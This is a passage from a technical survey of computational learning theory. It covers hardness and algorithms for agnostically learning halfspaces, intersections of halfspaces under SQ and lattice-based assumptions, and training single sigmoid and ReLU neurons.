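| Examples needed in principle | 10,000 |
| Labellings of 10,000 examples in a brute-force search | about 10^242 |
| Coefficients of a polynomial of degree 1/ε² = 100 | about 9 × 10^58 |
| Coefficients of a polynomial of degree 1/ε⁴ = 10,000 | about 10^242 |

The simpler formula n^(1/ε²) would give 10^200, an overestimate because the degree here is as large as the number of variables. Polynomial regression is far better than brute force but still impractical. With the original degree of 1/ε⁴, it would have no advantage over brute force. Even at ε = 0.25, the polynomial has about 2 × 10^19 coefficients.

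A learner that must output a halfspace can do almost as well. Tikhonov and Vasilyan (2026), in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, use the polynomial only to find out which directions matter. They fit it with the logistic loss, plus a penalty that discourages it from varying in many directions at once. They then keep the few directions in which it does vary noticeably, and search through the halfspaces whose weight vectors lie in the space these directions span. The running time is

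n^(O(1/ε²)) + (1/ε)^(O(1/ε^2.5)),

where the best earlier proper learner had 1/ε⁴ in the exponent of n. So in this problem, unlike that of three-term DNFs, the form of the answer makes little difference to the difficulty.

Polynomial regression also works when the inputs are uniformly random bit strings, and Kalai and colleagues used that case to argue that a much faster algorithm is unlikely. Their argument starts with noisy labels from a parity on k unknown bits. The majority function on those k bits is a halfspace, and the fraction of inputs on which it agrees with the parity exceeds one half by about 1/√k. If one bit is deleted from every input, the labels become random and independent of the remaining bits when the parity uses the deleted bit, but otherwise a halfspace still predicts them better than chance. An agnostic learner for halfspaces can therefore find the relevant bits one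 at a time. If the exponent in its running time were 1/ε^(2−β) for any β > 0, it would solve noisy parity faster than the method of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman.

### Lower bounds that match the exponent

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals* that, for Gaussian inputs, no statistical query (SQ) learner can do substantially better than polynomial regression, which itself has an SQ version. They proved this by constructing a hard learning problem when no good polynomial approximation exists.

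Suppose f is a step function and no polynomial of degree below k is within 2ε of f on average. By linear programming duality, there is a function g with values between −1 and 1 that is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree below k but has correlation at least 2ε with f. If the labels are random with average g(w·x) at each x, for some secret direction w, then the halfspace f(w·x) has error at most 1/2 − ε.

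Labels made from two different secret directions v and w have correlation at most |v·w|^k. In n dimensions there are exponentially many directions whose pairwise inner products are not much larger than 1/√n, so these correlations are about n^(−k/2). Much as with parities, an SQ learner then needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance of n^(−Ω(k)), and a learner with examples would need n^(Ω(k)) of them to answer a query that precisely. For a step function, k is of order 1/ε², so the exponent is the same as in the upper bound.

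SQ bounds don't cover every algorithm, as Gaussian elimination shows for parities. Until 2023, the best lower bound for unrestricted algorithms was n^(Ω(log(1/ε))), which Adam Klivans and Pravesh Kothari had derived from sparse noisy parities. Two independent papers then came close to the right exponent. Tiegel showed that, if worst-case lattice problems are hard, learning takes time n^(Ω̃(1/ε^(2−β))) for every β > 0, where the tilde hides a logarithmic factor. The hard instances there have ε of about 1/√n. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, assumed that LWE takes nearly exponential time and covered much larger values of ε, up to almost 1/√(log n). Their lower bound is

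n^(Ω(1/(ε√log n)^α)) for every α < 2,

as long as ε isn't so small that brute force would be faster.

### Turning noisy equations into stripes

The simplest proof of this kind is in Huang and Juba's 2026 paper. It starts from continuous LWE, rescaled so that the labels y = w·x + e (mod T) run from 0 to T, where T is the thickness of the layers. As before, w is the secret direction and e is Gaussian noise, here of typical size σ.

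We replace each label with +1 if it lies in the lower half of its range, from 0 to T/2, and with −1 otherwise. If the original labels were random, the new ones are fair coin flips independent of x, so every hypothesis has error exactly 1/2. If they came from a secret direction w, the new labels form alternating positive and negative stripes perpendicular to w, with edges blurred by the noise. The new label is then S(z + e), where z = w·x, e is the noise, and S is a square wave of period T that equals +1 on the first half of each period and −1 on the second.

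The halfspace sign(w·x) cuts straight through this pattern, with dozens of stripes of both signs on each side if T is small. It still does slightly better than chance. By symmetry both sides contribute equally, and it agrees with the label with probability 1/2 + A, where

A = ∫₀^∞ E[S(z + e)]·φ(z) dz.

Here E is the average over the noise, and φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the Gaussian density. To show that A is positive, Huang and Juba expand the square wave in its Fourier series. With ω = 2π/T,

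S(z) = (4/π)·[sin(ωz) + sin(3ωz)/3 + sin(5ωz)/5 + …].

Averaging over the noise multiplies the term with frequency mω by e^(−m²ω²σ²/2). This shrinks the waves, the fast ones most of all, but doesn't shift them. Each remaining term has a positive integral against φ, because φ decreases as z grows, so every positive hump of the sine gets more weight than the negative hump that follows it. All terms help, and keeping only the first gives

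A ≥ (T/(2π²))·e^(−2π²σ²/T²).

For T = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, the bound guarantees that the halfspace is right at least 50.4% of the time. Adding up the series gives about 50.7%.

An agnostic learner whose ε is sufficiently far below A must therefore find a hypothesis that beats guessing when the stripes are present. Testing this hypothesis on fresh examples distinguishes the two cases, which solves continuous LWE. Huang and Juba require the learner to output a halfspace, but the argument also applies to improper learners, because no hypothesis of any form can predict coin flips better than chance.

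Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren use the same stripes with a less direct argument. They take two parallel halfspaces facing in opposite directions, with boundaries at T/6 and T/3. The two disagree except between the boundaries, where both answer +1 and are nearly always right. Their errors therefore add up to less than 1, so at least one has error below 1/2. Since neither boundary passes through the origin, this proof doesn't show whether learning is easier when the hyperplane must pass through it. Tiegel had already used the halfspace through the origin, comparing neighbouring stripes directly, but only for layers about 1/√n thick. Huang and Juba's argument also works for thicker layers.

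### The remaining gap

Thicker layers give a larger A and therefore rule out a larger ε. To get them, Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren start from a version of LWE whose secret has only k nonzero entries, which leads to layers of thickness about 1/√(k log n). A small k makes the secret easier to guess, since there are only about n^k places to look. If k is a small power of log n, this is still more than polynomial, and the assumption about LWE implies that no other method is much faster. The advantage A is then about 1/(log n)^(1/2+c) for a small c. Huang and Juba conclude that, if LWE takes nearly exponential time, no polynomial-time learner reaches

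OPT + 1/(log n)^(1/2+c)

for any constant c > 0, even when the competing halfspaces all have boundaries through the origin.

The table compares this with polynomial regression. In the last column, c stands for any positive constant.

| ε | Time for polynomial regression | Lower bound from LWE |
|---|---|---|
| constant | n^(O(1)) | none |
| 1/log log n | n^(O((log log n)²)) | none |
| 1/√(log n) | n^(O(log n)) | none |
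| 1/log n | n^(O((log n)²)) | n^((log n)^(1−c)) |
| n^(−0.1) | n^(O(n^0.2)) | n^(n^(0.2−c)) |

An algorithm outside the SQ model might therefore still reach OPT + 1/√(log n) in polynomial time. The improvement would be modest, because 1/√(log n) falls very slowly. With natural logarithms, it is still 0.27 in a million dimensions.

### A constant factor instead of a small excess

All these results concern an additive goal, OPT + ε. A learner can instead aim for an error of at most a constant times OPT. With Gaussian inputs, achieving a factor of 2 or 3 takes far less computation, and it may be acceptable when OPT is 1%. But if the best halfspace is wrong on 40% of the examples, a factor of 2 is useless and only the additive guarantee is useful.

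Kalai and colleagues came close to this for halfspaces through the origin and inputs on a sphere, using something like the degree-1 version of polynomial regression. Their method takes the average of y·x as the weight vector. With correct labels and Gaussian inputs, this average points in the direction of the true w. An adversary who controls a fraction OPT of the labels does the most damage by flipping those of the most distant inputs. If it flips the 1% that tilt the average most in some direction perpendicular to w, the average tilts by about 4 degrees, and the resulting halfspace disagrees with the true one on about 2% of inputs. In general, the error is of order OPT·√(log(1/OPT)), where the square root comes from how far out the most extreme inputs lie.

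Later algorithms removed the square root, achieving error O(OPT) + ε in time polynomial in n and 1/ε. An algorithm by Pranjal Awasthi, Maria-Florina Balcan and Philip Long repeatedly refits the halfspace using only inputs close to its current boundary. Amit Daniely reduced the factor multiplying OPT to 1 + μ for any constant μ > 0. These methods rely on the inputs being spread out, so that no narrow strip contains much of the probability. In 2021, Diakonikolas and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm with error O(OPT) for any discrete distribution, even though the additive goal can be met for random bit strings.

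The lower bounds don't contradict these algorithms, because in the hard instances OPT is barely below 1/2. If OPT is 49.6%, guessing by coin flip already has an error of about 1.01 times OPT. Tiegel notes that OPT is close to 1/2 in every known lower bound for Gaussian inputs, whereas for arbitrary inputs learning is hard even when OPT is tiny.

Huang and Juba also study an auditing problem that is hard even to approximate within a constant factor. An auditor examines yes/no decisions about people and looks for a group, defined by a halfspace, that gets "yes" unusually often or unusually rarely. The auditor measures unfairness by the gap between the share of people who are in the group and get "yes" and the share expected if decisions were unrelated to membership. For coin-flip decisions this gap is zero for every group, and for striped ones it is positive for the group on one side of the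 secret hyperplane. An auditor that always found a group with at least one-thousandth of the greatest unfairness could therefore tell these cases apart. Under the same assumption about LWE, no efficient auditor can guarantee finding such a group.

### Checking that the inputs are Gaussian

In practice, we rarely know that the inputs are Gaussian, and no finite sample can establish it. A uniform distribution over a huge finite set of Gaussian samples looks the same until a point repeats. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) therefore proposed testable learning, which pairs the learner with a tester that may reject the data. The tester must usually accept if the inputs are Gaussian. For every distribution, the probability that the tester accepts and the learner's error exceeds OPT + ε must be small. For halfspaces, it is enough to check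 that the low-degree moments, which are averages of products of a few coordinates, are close to their Gaussian values. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that low-degree polynomials approximate halfspaces well under every distribution that passes this check, so polynomial regression works there too. Testing and learning together took time n^(Õ(1/ε⁴)), which a follow-up paper reduced to n^(Õ(1/ε²)), essentially the running time of learning alone. *Tester-Learners for Halfspaces* (2023) introduced universal versions, which must accept every distribution in a whole family.

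For some classes, testing the input distribution makes learning much slower. Under Gaussian inputs, a learner can agnostically learn convex sets in time n^(Õ(√n/ε⁴)), but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that any tester-learner pair for convex sets needs time 2^(Ω(n)).

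## Intersections of a few halfspaces

The hardness results in the last two sections depend on wrong labels. When every label is correct, linear programming learns a single halfspace efficiently. Learning a rule that combines several halfspaces seems to be hard even with correct labels.

The intersection of k halfspaces labels a point 1 if all k of them label it 1, and 0 otherwise. The points with label 1 form a convex region with at most k flat faces. For example, a clinical trial uses such a rule if it admits only patients who pass all k scoring tests.

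Sample size is not what makes intersections of a few halfspaces hard to learn, because their VC dimension is small. By Sauer's lemma, one halfspace in n dimensions can label m points in at most (em/(n+1))^(n+1) ways, so an intersection of k halfspaces can label them in at most the k-th power of that number. Shattering the points requires all 2^m labellings, so m can be at most of order nk·log k. In 100 dimensions, the VC dimension is 101 for one halfspace and at most 942 for an intersection of two. Mónika Csikós, Nabil Mustafa and Andrey Kupavskii proved in 2019 that the nk·log k bound is tight up to a constant factor when n is at least 4.

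Linear programming fails because of the examples with label 0. An example with label 1 gives one inequality for every halfspace. An example with label 0 lies outside at least one halfspace, but the label doesn't show which one. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. If a learner had a halfspace assigned to each of these examples correctly, it could find the halfspaces one at a time, but there are 2^1000 ways to divide 1,000 such examples between two halfspaces.

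### Fitting two halfspaces to a sample

Blum and Rivest proved in 1988, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, that it is NP-complete to decide whether some intersection of two halfspaces fits a given sample. They needed this for their theorem about a network with three threshold neurons. Their proof starts from set splitting, the hypergraph problem that Pitt and Valiant used for two-term DNFs. Given n elements and a list of sets, the task is to colour each element red or blue so that every set contains both colours. The sample consists of

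- the origin, with label 1;
- for each element i, the point with a single 1 in position i, with label 0;
- for each set, the point with 1s at the positions of its elements, with label 1.

Take three elements and the sets {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The points 000, 110 and 011 get label 1, while 100, 010 and 001 get label 0. Colouring elements 1 and 3 red and element 2 blue splits both sets, and it gives two halfspaces:

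- −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ ≥ −1/2, which rejects only 100 and 001;
- 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ ≥ −1/2, which rejects only 010.

In general, the red halfspace has weight −1 on red elements and weight n on blue ones. Every set contains a blue element and at most n − 1 red ones, so the weights in a set add up to at least 1, and the halfspace accepts the set's point.

Conversely, suppose two halfspaces fit the sample. Call one red and the other blue, and give each element the colour of a halfspace that rejects its point. If all elements of some set were red, the red halfspace w·x + b ≥ 0 would reject each of their points, so each of their weights would be below −b. It accepts the origin, so b is at least 0. The sum of the set's weights plus b would then be negative, and the halfspace would reject the set's point, which has label 1. The same argument applies to blue, so every set contains both colours. If we add the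 set {1, 3} to the example, every colouring leaves some set with only one colour, so no two halfspaces fit.

An improper learner can fit all these samples without splitting anything. If each set has at least two elements, the points with label 0 are exactly those with a single 1, so the rule

(x₁ + … + xₙ − 1)² ≥ 1/2

is always correct. Even n halfspaces are enough, since each can cut off one of the points with label 0. Alekhnovich and colleagues showed that a constant number of halfspaces doesn't help: learning two halfspaces remains hard, unless NP = RP, if the learner may answer with an intersection of any fixed number of them.

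Some intersections of two halfspaces, such as Blum's example of an AND of two ORs, can be multiplied out into a form that is easy to learn, as three-term DNFs can. The natural extension to arbitrary halfspaces would be to use a polynomial threshold function, but Alexander Sherstov proved that some intersections of two halfspaces on n-bit strings require a polynomial of degree proportional to n. Learning such a polynomial by linear programming would mean solving for exponentially many coefficients.

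### Parallel pancakes

In 2006, Adam Klivans and Sherstov gave the first cryptographic evidence that even improper learners cannot learn intersections of halfspaces efficiently. They showed that an intersection of halfspaces can compute the decryption function of Regev's LWE-based encryption system if the inputs include all products of two coordinates. By Kearns and Valiant's eavesdropper argument, if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, then no efficient learner can do even slightly better than guessing on intersections of N^c halfspaces in N dimensions, for any constant c > 0.

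In *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (2026, first presented in 2024), Tiegel proves hardness with far fewer halfspaces and without an encryption system. The proof uses the parallel pancakes distribution. This distribution is Gaussian in every direction except a secret direction w, along which the points lie in thin layers.

As a small example, suppose that for points with label 1, w·x is close to −√3, 0 or √3, with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. For points with label 0, suppose it is close to −1 or 1, with probability 1/2 each. The layers alternate between the two labels, but both groups have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0 along w, like a standard Gaussian. The average of any product of up to three coordinates is therefore the same for both labels. The groups first differ in the fourth moment, which is 3 for label 1 and 1 for label 0. A learner that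 doesn't know w can only look for this difference in products of four coordinates, where it is typically about 1/n².

Two conditions carve out the layers with label 0:

(w·x + 1)² > 1/10 and (w·x − 1)² > 1/10.

A point has label 1 exactly when both conditions hold. Each condition is quadratic in x, so it becomes a halfspace when the inputs include all products of two coordinates. An intersection of two halfspaces in about n²/2 dimensions therefore labels all the data correctly.

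If each label has up to k layers, placed at the roots of two successive Hermite polynomials, the two groups agree in at least k moments, and k halfspaces are enough to separate them. Tiegel uses this to prove a lower bound for statistical query (SQ) learners without relying on any unproved assumption. To do noticeably better than guessing on intersections of k halfspaces in N dimensions, an SQ learner needs either answers accurate to within N^(−Ω(k)) or 2^(N^Ω(1)) queries. The bound holds for all k up to a small power of N.

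This rules out efficient SQ learners if k grows with N, however slowly. If k is fixed, N^(−Ω(k)) is only one over a polynomial, so the theorem doesn't rule out an efficient SQ learner. It also doesn't apply to methods outside the SQ model. These instances can't give a much better bound. If we move the constant in each of the k quadratic expressions to the left and multiply the expressions, the product is negative exactly on the layers with label 0, because at most one factor is negative at any point. The product is therefore a polynomial of degree 2k that gives the right labels, and linear programming finds such a polynomial in time N^(O(k)). Tiegel concludes that stronger bounds need instances that no low-degree polynomial can label, and Sherstov's intersections of two halfspaces have that property.

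### Fewer halfspaces in more dimensions

To cover all algorithms, Tiegel takes the layers from continuous LWE in n dimensions. About 2n + 1 layers of each label contain nearly all the probability. Using one quadratic condition for each layer of label 0 gives hardness only for intersections of about √N halfspaces. Adding useless coordinates to the inputs raises N and lowers the number of halfspaces to any function of N that grows faster than log N, but no further.

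Tiegel instead lets each condition be a polynomial of degree 2d that cuts out d layers. Then k = (2n + 1)/d halfspaces suffice, but the number of dimensions rises to about n^(2d). For n = 1,000, increasing d from 1 to 3 reduces the number of halfspaces from 2,001 to 667 and raises the number of dimensions from about 500,000 to 1.4 × 10^15. Since the polynomials together cover all the layers, no label is wrong, unlike in Tiegel's proof for agnostic learning.

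If continuous LWE takes time 2^(Ω(n)), learning k halfspaces takes time at least

N^(Ω(k/(log k + log log N))),

for k up to about √N. This is more than polynomial as soon as k grows faster than log log N. The assumption is that no quantum algorithm with time and samples 2^(o(n)) can approximate, within a polynomial factor, either the length of the shortest vector in a lattice or a full set of short independent vectors. If these problems merely take time 2^(n^(1−δ)) for every constant δ > 0, the theorem still covers any k that grows at least as fast as a fixed positive power of log N.

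### Any growing number

*From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) gets below log log N under a less standard assumption. A generator is local if each output bit depends on only a constant number K of the seed's bits. In a design by Goldreich, each output bit is a fixed function P of the seed bits at K random, public positions. Daniely and Vardi assume that for every s > 1, there are K and P for which this generator turns n random bits into n^s bits that no efficient test can reliably distinguish from random ones.

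In the reduction, each example lists K positions, and its label is the corresponding output bit. Each position is encoded as a block of n bits with a 0 at that position and 1s elsewhere. For every pattern that P accepts, one AND checks whether the seed has this pattern at the listed positions. To check that a seed bit is 1, for instance, the AND requires a 1 at every place in that bit's block where the seed has a 0. The labels therefore follow a DNF with at most 2^K terms, and the negation of such a DNF is an intersection of 2^K halfspaces. A learner could predict further output bits, which would be impossible if the bits were random.

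The argument needs enough output bits for the learner's sample, so a learner that uses a larger polynomial number of examples requires a larger s and possibly a larger K. No fixed number of terms makes DNFs hard for every learner, because DNFs with a fixed number of terms are efficiently learnable. But if the number of halfspaces grows with n, it eventually exceeds 2^K for every K.

For a fixed number of halfspaces, Daniely and Vardi use a particular P, the parity of a few bits combined with the majority of some others. With this P, they show that learning k halfspaces takes time at least n^(βk) for some constant β. A conjecture by Benny Applebaum and Shachar Lovett would allow β = 1/11. With that value, the bound is about n^9 for 100 halfspaces, which is a real obstacle, but only n^0.18 for two, which is less than the time needed to read one example.

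| Number of halfspaces in N dimensions | Assumption that makes improper learning hard |
|---|---|
| N^c for a constant c > 0 | Worst-case lattice problems take more than polynomial time |
| Faster than log N | Random K-SAT formulas are hard to refute (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2016) |
| Faster than log log N | Worst-case lattice problems take exponential time, even on quantum computers |
| Growing at any rate | Local generators with every polynomial output length exist |
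| Two | None known |

The halfspaces can also each depend on very few variables. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) studies functions that depend on only κ of N input bits. Such a function is an intersection of at most 2^κ halfspaces, each of which reads only those κ bits. If LWE takes exponential time, these intersections are hard to learn once κ grows faster than log log N · log log log N. This result requires more halfspaces than Tiegel's theorem does.

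### What a margin buys

Scale the inputs to length at most 1, and suppose that every example lies at distance at least ρ from the boundaries of the halfspaces. Patel and Vempala (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin*, learn an intersection of k halfspaces in time

2^(O(√(n·log(1/ρ)·log k))),

up to factors polynomial in k, 1/ρ and 1/ε. For n halfspaces with a margin of 1/n, all earlier algorithms took exponential time.

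They handle credit assignment by guessing:

1. Draw a very large set of examples with label 1 and a small set with label 0.
2. Pick a random halfspace among those that accept the whole large set and reject the whole small set. If there is none, start again.
3. If most of the points this halfspace rejects have label 0, predict 0 there and flip a coin elsewhere.

At least one halfspace of the target rejects at least 1/k of the points with label 0, so it may by chance reject the entire small set. If it does, it qualifies in step 2. Because of the margin, so do all halfspaces close to it, which make up at least about (ρ/(1+ρ))^n of all weight vectors. A useless halfspace, which rejects almost nothing, is unlikely to reject the whole small set. About √(n·log(2/ρ)/log k) examples in that set are enough to make useless halfspaces a minority of those that qualify. Boosting turns the resulting weak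 learner into a strong one.

With 100 halfspaces in 100 dimensions and ρ = 0.01, the small set has 11 examples, and the lucky outcome the method needs has probability at least 1 in 10^22. The method is therefore far from practical, but for about √n halfspaces, no SQ learner can be much faster, by an SQ lower bound. Patel and Vempala extend the method to data where most, but not necessarily all, of the points with label 0 are separated from the region with label 1. This extension covers the pancake distributions, so the upper bound applies to the instances used to prove the lower bounds.

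A margin helps much more when there are few halfspaces. An older algorithm by Klivans and Rocco Servedio learns an intersection of k halfspaces with margin ρ in time about (k/ρ)^(k·log k·log(1/ρ)). For two halfspaces with a margin of one over a polynomial in n, this is roughly n^(log n), only slightly more than polynomial.

### Two halfspaces under an arbitrary distribution

Nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can learn intersections of two halfspaces without a margin or some other condition on the inputs. *Beyond Multi-Index Models* (November 2026) lists the question as open, and none of the 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science in the *OpenAI Math Collection* settles it. Efficient algorithms do exist for intersections of any constant number of halfspaces when the inputs are Gaussian or uniform.

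Tiegel sees no evidence of hardness for two halfspaces apart from structural results like Sherstov's, but *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (2026) refers to "plausible evidence of hardness" in earlier work. That evidence concerns learners that answer with halfspaces or polynomials. As three-term DNFs show, it is weak evidence about learners that may answer in any form.

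The best known algorithm, from *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026), is the first to run in less than exponential time, taking 2^(Õ(√n)) for two halfspaces. It first transforms the data so that the boundaries pass through the origin, all inputs have length 1, and at least about 1/n of them lie at distance 1/√n or more from the boundary of the first halfspace, w·x ≥ 0. It then draws a random vector g and relies on g pointing unusually far in the direction of w, which happens with probability 2^(−Õ(√n)).

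Suppose it does, and suppose enough of the distant points lie inside the first halfspace. The learner keeps only points for which g·x is large. A distant point inside the first halfspace is at least n³ times as likely to be kept as a point outside it, so nearly all the kept points lie inside. Their labels then depend only on the second halfspace, which linear programming can find. If the distant points lie mostly outside the first halfspace, the learner instead keeps points for which g·x is very negative, and nearly all of these have label 0. Either way, the learner can predict well on a small part of the data, which is enough for boosting to produce an accurate predictor overall.

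Alman and colleagues extend the method to arbitrary Boolean functions of k halfspaces, in time 2^(√n·(log n)^(O(k))). The extension is harder because selecting points to fix one halfspace can undo the selection that fixed another. They therefore make the earlier selections stricter. If a later selection still undoes an earlier one, many of the remaining points must lie unusually far from the other halfspace's boundary, and the algorithm starts again from that halfspace with a larger margin.

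## A single neuron

A neuron in a neural network usually outputs a number instead of a yes or no. It computes σ(w·x + b), where w is a list of n weights, b is an offset and σ is a fixed function called the activation. If σ is a step from 0 to 1, the neuron is a halfspace. Two more common activations are the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the ReLU, max(0, z), which is zero for negative z and linear for positive z. The labels y are now numbers too, and the learner usually looks for a hypothesis h with small squared loss, which is the average of (h(x) − y)². In this section, unless another loss is named, OPT is the smallest squared loss that any neuron of the given kind achieves.

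### Pseudo-dimension

Real-valued functions can produce infinitely many lists of outputs on a sample, so counting labellings no longer works. The pseudo-dimension compares outputs with thresholds instead. A class shatters the points x₁, …, xₘ if there are thresholds r₁, …, rₘ such that, for every subset of the points, some function in the class exceeds rᵢ at exactly the points xᵢ in that subset. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

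The pseudo-dimension of a neuron with n inputs and a continuous, increasing activation σ is n + 1, the same as the VC dimension of halfspaces. The output σ(z) exceeds a threshold r exactly when z exceeds some number s, so each threshold rᵢ on the output becomes a threshold sᵢ on w·xᵢ + b. (A threshold that σ always or never exceeds can't be used for shattering.) If all the thresholds are equal, the neuron can separate points as a halfspace does, so it shatters n + 1 points.

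It cannot shatter n + 2 points, by nearly the same argument as for halfspaces. We can make Σaᵢsᵢ ≥ 0 by reversing the signs of all the numbers aᵢ in that proof if necessary. If a neuron exceeded its thresholds exactly where aᵢ is positive, the sum of aᵢ(w·xᵢ + b − sᵢ) would be positive. But this sum equals −Σaᵢsᵢ, which is at most 0, so no neuron can do this.

Instead of counting labellings, the sample bounds use a covering number, which is the number of functions needed to come close to every function in the class on a given sample. *The Pseudo-Dimension and Fat-Shattering Dimension* (Anthony and Bartlett, 2010) describes it as a generalisation of the count of labellings. Haussler used the pseudo-dimension to bound the covering number for every distribution. For outputs and labels between 0 and 1, about n/ε² examples are enough to come within ε of OPT, up to a logarithmic factor. In 100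 dimensions with ε = 0.05, that is again about 40,000 examples.

### Many local minima in the squared loss

The usual way to train a neuron is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. It can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the loss, although much better weights exist elsewhere. *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, 1996) constructs samples of m examples in n dimensions on which the squared loss of a sigmoid neuron has ⌊m/n⌋ⁿ local minima, where ⌊m/n⌋ is m/n rounded down.

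One of their illustrations has a single weight w and two examples, the input 10 with label 0.55 and the input 0.7 with label 0.25. The total squared error has a minimum of 0.06 near w = 0.013 and another of 0.30 near w = −1.57. Between them it rises to 0.32, so gradient descent from w = −1 ends up at the worse minimum. The worse minimum exists because the sigmoid flattens out. At w = −1.57 the neuron's output on the input 10 is almost exactly 0 and hardly changes with w, so only the second example affects the slope of the error.

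Auer and his co-authors get exponentially many minima by giving each coordinate its own examples, which are zero in all other coordinates. The total error is then a sum of functions that each depend on one weight, and choosing one local minimum of each function gives a local minimum of the sum. Five examples for each of two coordinates can give 25 minima. Using the two examples above for each of 100 coordinates gives 2^100 minima, or about 10^30.

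Yet this sample is easy to fit, because a learner can minimise the error separately for each weight by trying values on a fine grid. Gradient descent on a particular loss may fail from many starting points if that loss has many local minima, but another algorithm need not use gradient descent.

Another loss can also remove the bad minima. Auer and colleagues define a matching loss for every differentiable increasing activation. Its slope with respect to w·x is σ(w·x) − y, which never decreases as w·x grows, so the loss is convex. For the sigmoid, it is the loss that logistic regression minimises. On the two examples above, its only minimum is also near w = 0.013. One step of gradient descent on an example replaces w by

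w − η·(σ(w·x) − y)·x,

where η is a small step size.

If the errors in the labels average out to zero at every input, the average label at x is σ(w*·x) for some w*. The average matching loss then has zero slope at w*, so w* minimises it. Efficient algorithms handle this kind of noise for any input distribution on the unit ball, even when the learner isn't told the activation, provided the activation is increasing and not too steep. Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models*, credit this result to two papers from 2009 and 2011. If the errors are arbitrary, a few distant, wrongly labelled examples can pull the minimiser of the matching loss away from a good w, as with the hinge loss. This is because the matching loss of a sigmoid keeps growing as w·x moves further to the wrong side, while the squared error stays below 1.

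With exact labels, even the squared loss has no bad local minima. Auer et al. prove that it never decreases along a straight line leading away from weights that fit perfectly. But gradient descent can still be extremely slow. At w·x + b = 20, the slope of the sigmoid is about 2 × 10^(−9), so even a badly misclassified example has almost no effect on the weights. Solving linear equations avoids this problem. The sigmoid is invertible, so each exact label gives the value of w·x + b, and n + 1 suitable examples determine w and b.

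### NP-hardness of fitting a neuron

A hardness proof that covers every algorithm has to start from a known hard problem instead of the shape of the loss. Šíma (2002), in *Training a Single Sigmoidal Neuron Is Hard*, proved that it is NP-hard to find weights for a sigmoid neuron that bring its total squared error on a given sample within 1 of the smallest possible. It is also NP-hard to bring the average error within 5/(12n) of the smallest possible. For n = 100, that margin is about 0.004, so the result for average error doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm that comes within 0.01. Hush (1999), in *Training a Sigmoidal Node Is Hard*, had obtained a similar result for absolute errors. For a single ReLU, Manurangsi and Reichman (2018), in *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)*, proved that even approximately minimising the squared error is NP-hard.

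Like the NP-hardness results for halfspaces, these theorems don't cover improper learners.

### The ReLU with exact and arbitrary labels

A ReLU isn't invertible, but it is still easy to learn when the labels are exact. A positive label y gives the equation w·x = y, and a label of 0 gives the inequality w·x ≤ 0. Linear programming finds weights that satisfy all these conditions. An offset can be treated as an extra weight on a coordinate that always equals 1.

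When the labels may be wrong in any pattern, the result depends on the inputs and on how close to OPT the learner must get. Goel, Kanade and colleagues (2016), in *Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time*, gave an agnostic learner for inputs and weights of length at most 1 and labels in [0, 1]. It comes within ε of OPT in time

2^(O(1/ε)) · n^(O(1)),

whatever the distribution of the inputs. This is polynomial in n for constant ε, and even for ε as small as 1/log n.

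The learner uses polynomials, as in polynomial regression for halfspaces. A ReLU has a kink where a halfspace has a jump, so a polynomial can approximate it closely at every point of the interval [−1, 1], which contains z = w·x. For example, (z + z²)/2 + 1/16 is within 1/16 of max(0, z) on the whole interval, and a polynomial of degree of order 1/ε achieves an error of at most ε. No polynomial can approximate a jump this closely at every point, so polynomial regression for halfspaces needs the Gaussian distribution to make the region around the jump unlikely.

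A polynomial of degree k in n variables has roughly n^k coefficients, but the learner never writes them down. It treats the products of up to k coordinates as a long feature vector. The inner product of the vectors for two inputs x and x′ is simply

1 + t + t² + … + t^k, with t = x·x′.

The best polynomial is a weighted sum of the sample's feature vectors, so the learner needs only the inner products of those vectors and one weight per example. The number of examples it needs depends on the sum of the polynomial's squared coefficients, which is at most 2^(O(1/ε)), not on the number of coefficients.

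Goel et al. mainly study a stricter goal, reliable learning, where the hypothesis must almost never give a positive value when the label is 0. Their example is a newspaper that automatically rejects some reader comments and ranks the rest by quality. Publishing an abusive comment may do the newspaper more harm than rejecting one that just passes the threshold for publication.

The restriction on length is strong. If the inputs are spread evenly over the unit sphere in 10,000 dimensions, w·x is typically about 0.01, and always answering 0 has a squared loss of only 0.00005 when the labels are exact, so an ε of 0.05 is meaningless. Standard Gaussian inputs have length about √n, and rescaling them to length 1 makes the weights √n times longer. The polynomial then needs a degree of about √n/ε, and the running time grows to 2^(O(√n/ε)).

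### Sparse parities hidden in a ReLU

On the Boolean cube, where inputs are n-bit strings, Goel and colleagues show that a learner of this kind would solve the problem of learning sparse parities with noise. A ReLU with an offset can compute an AND of k bits exactly, as

max(0, x₁ + … + x_k − (k − 1)).

For three bits, this is 1 on the input 111 and 0 on the other seven. Suppose the labels are the parity of the same three bits:

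| Number of 1s among the three bits | Such inputs | Parity | max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

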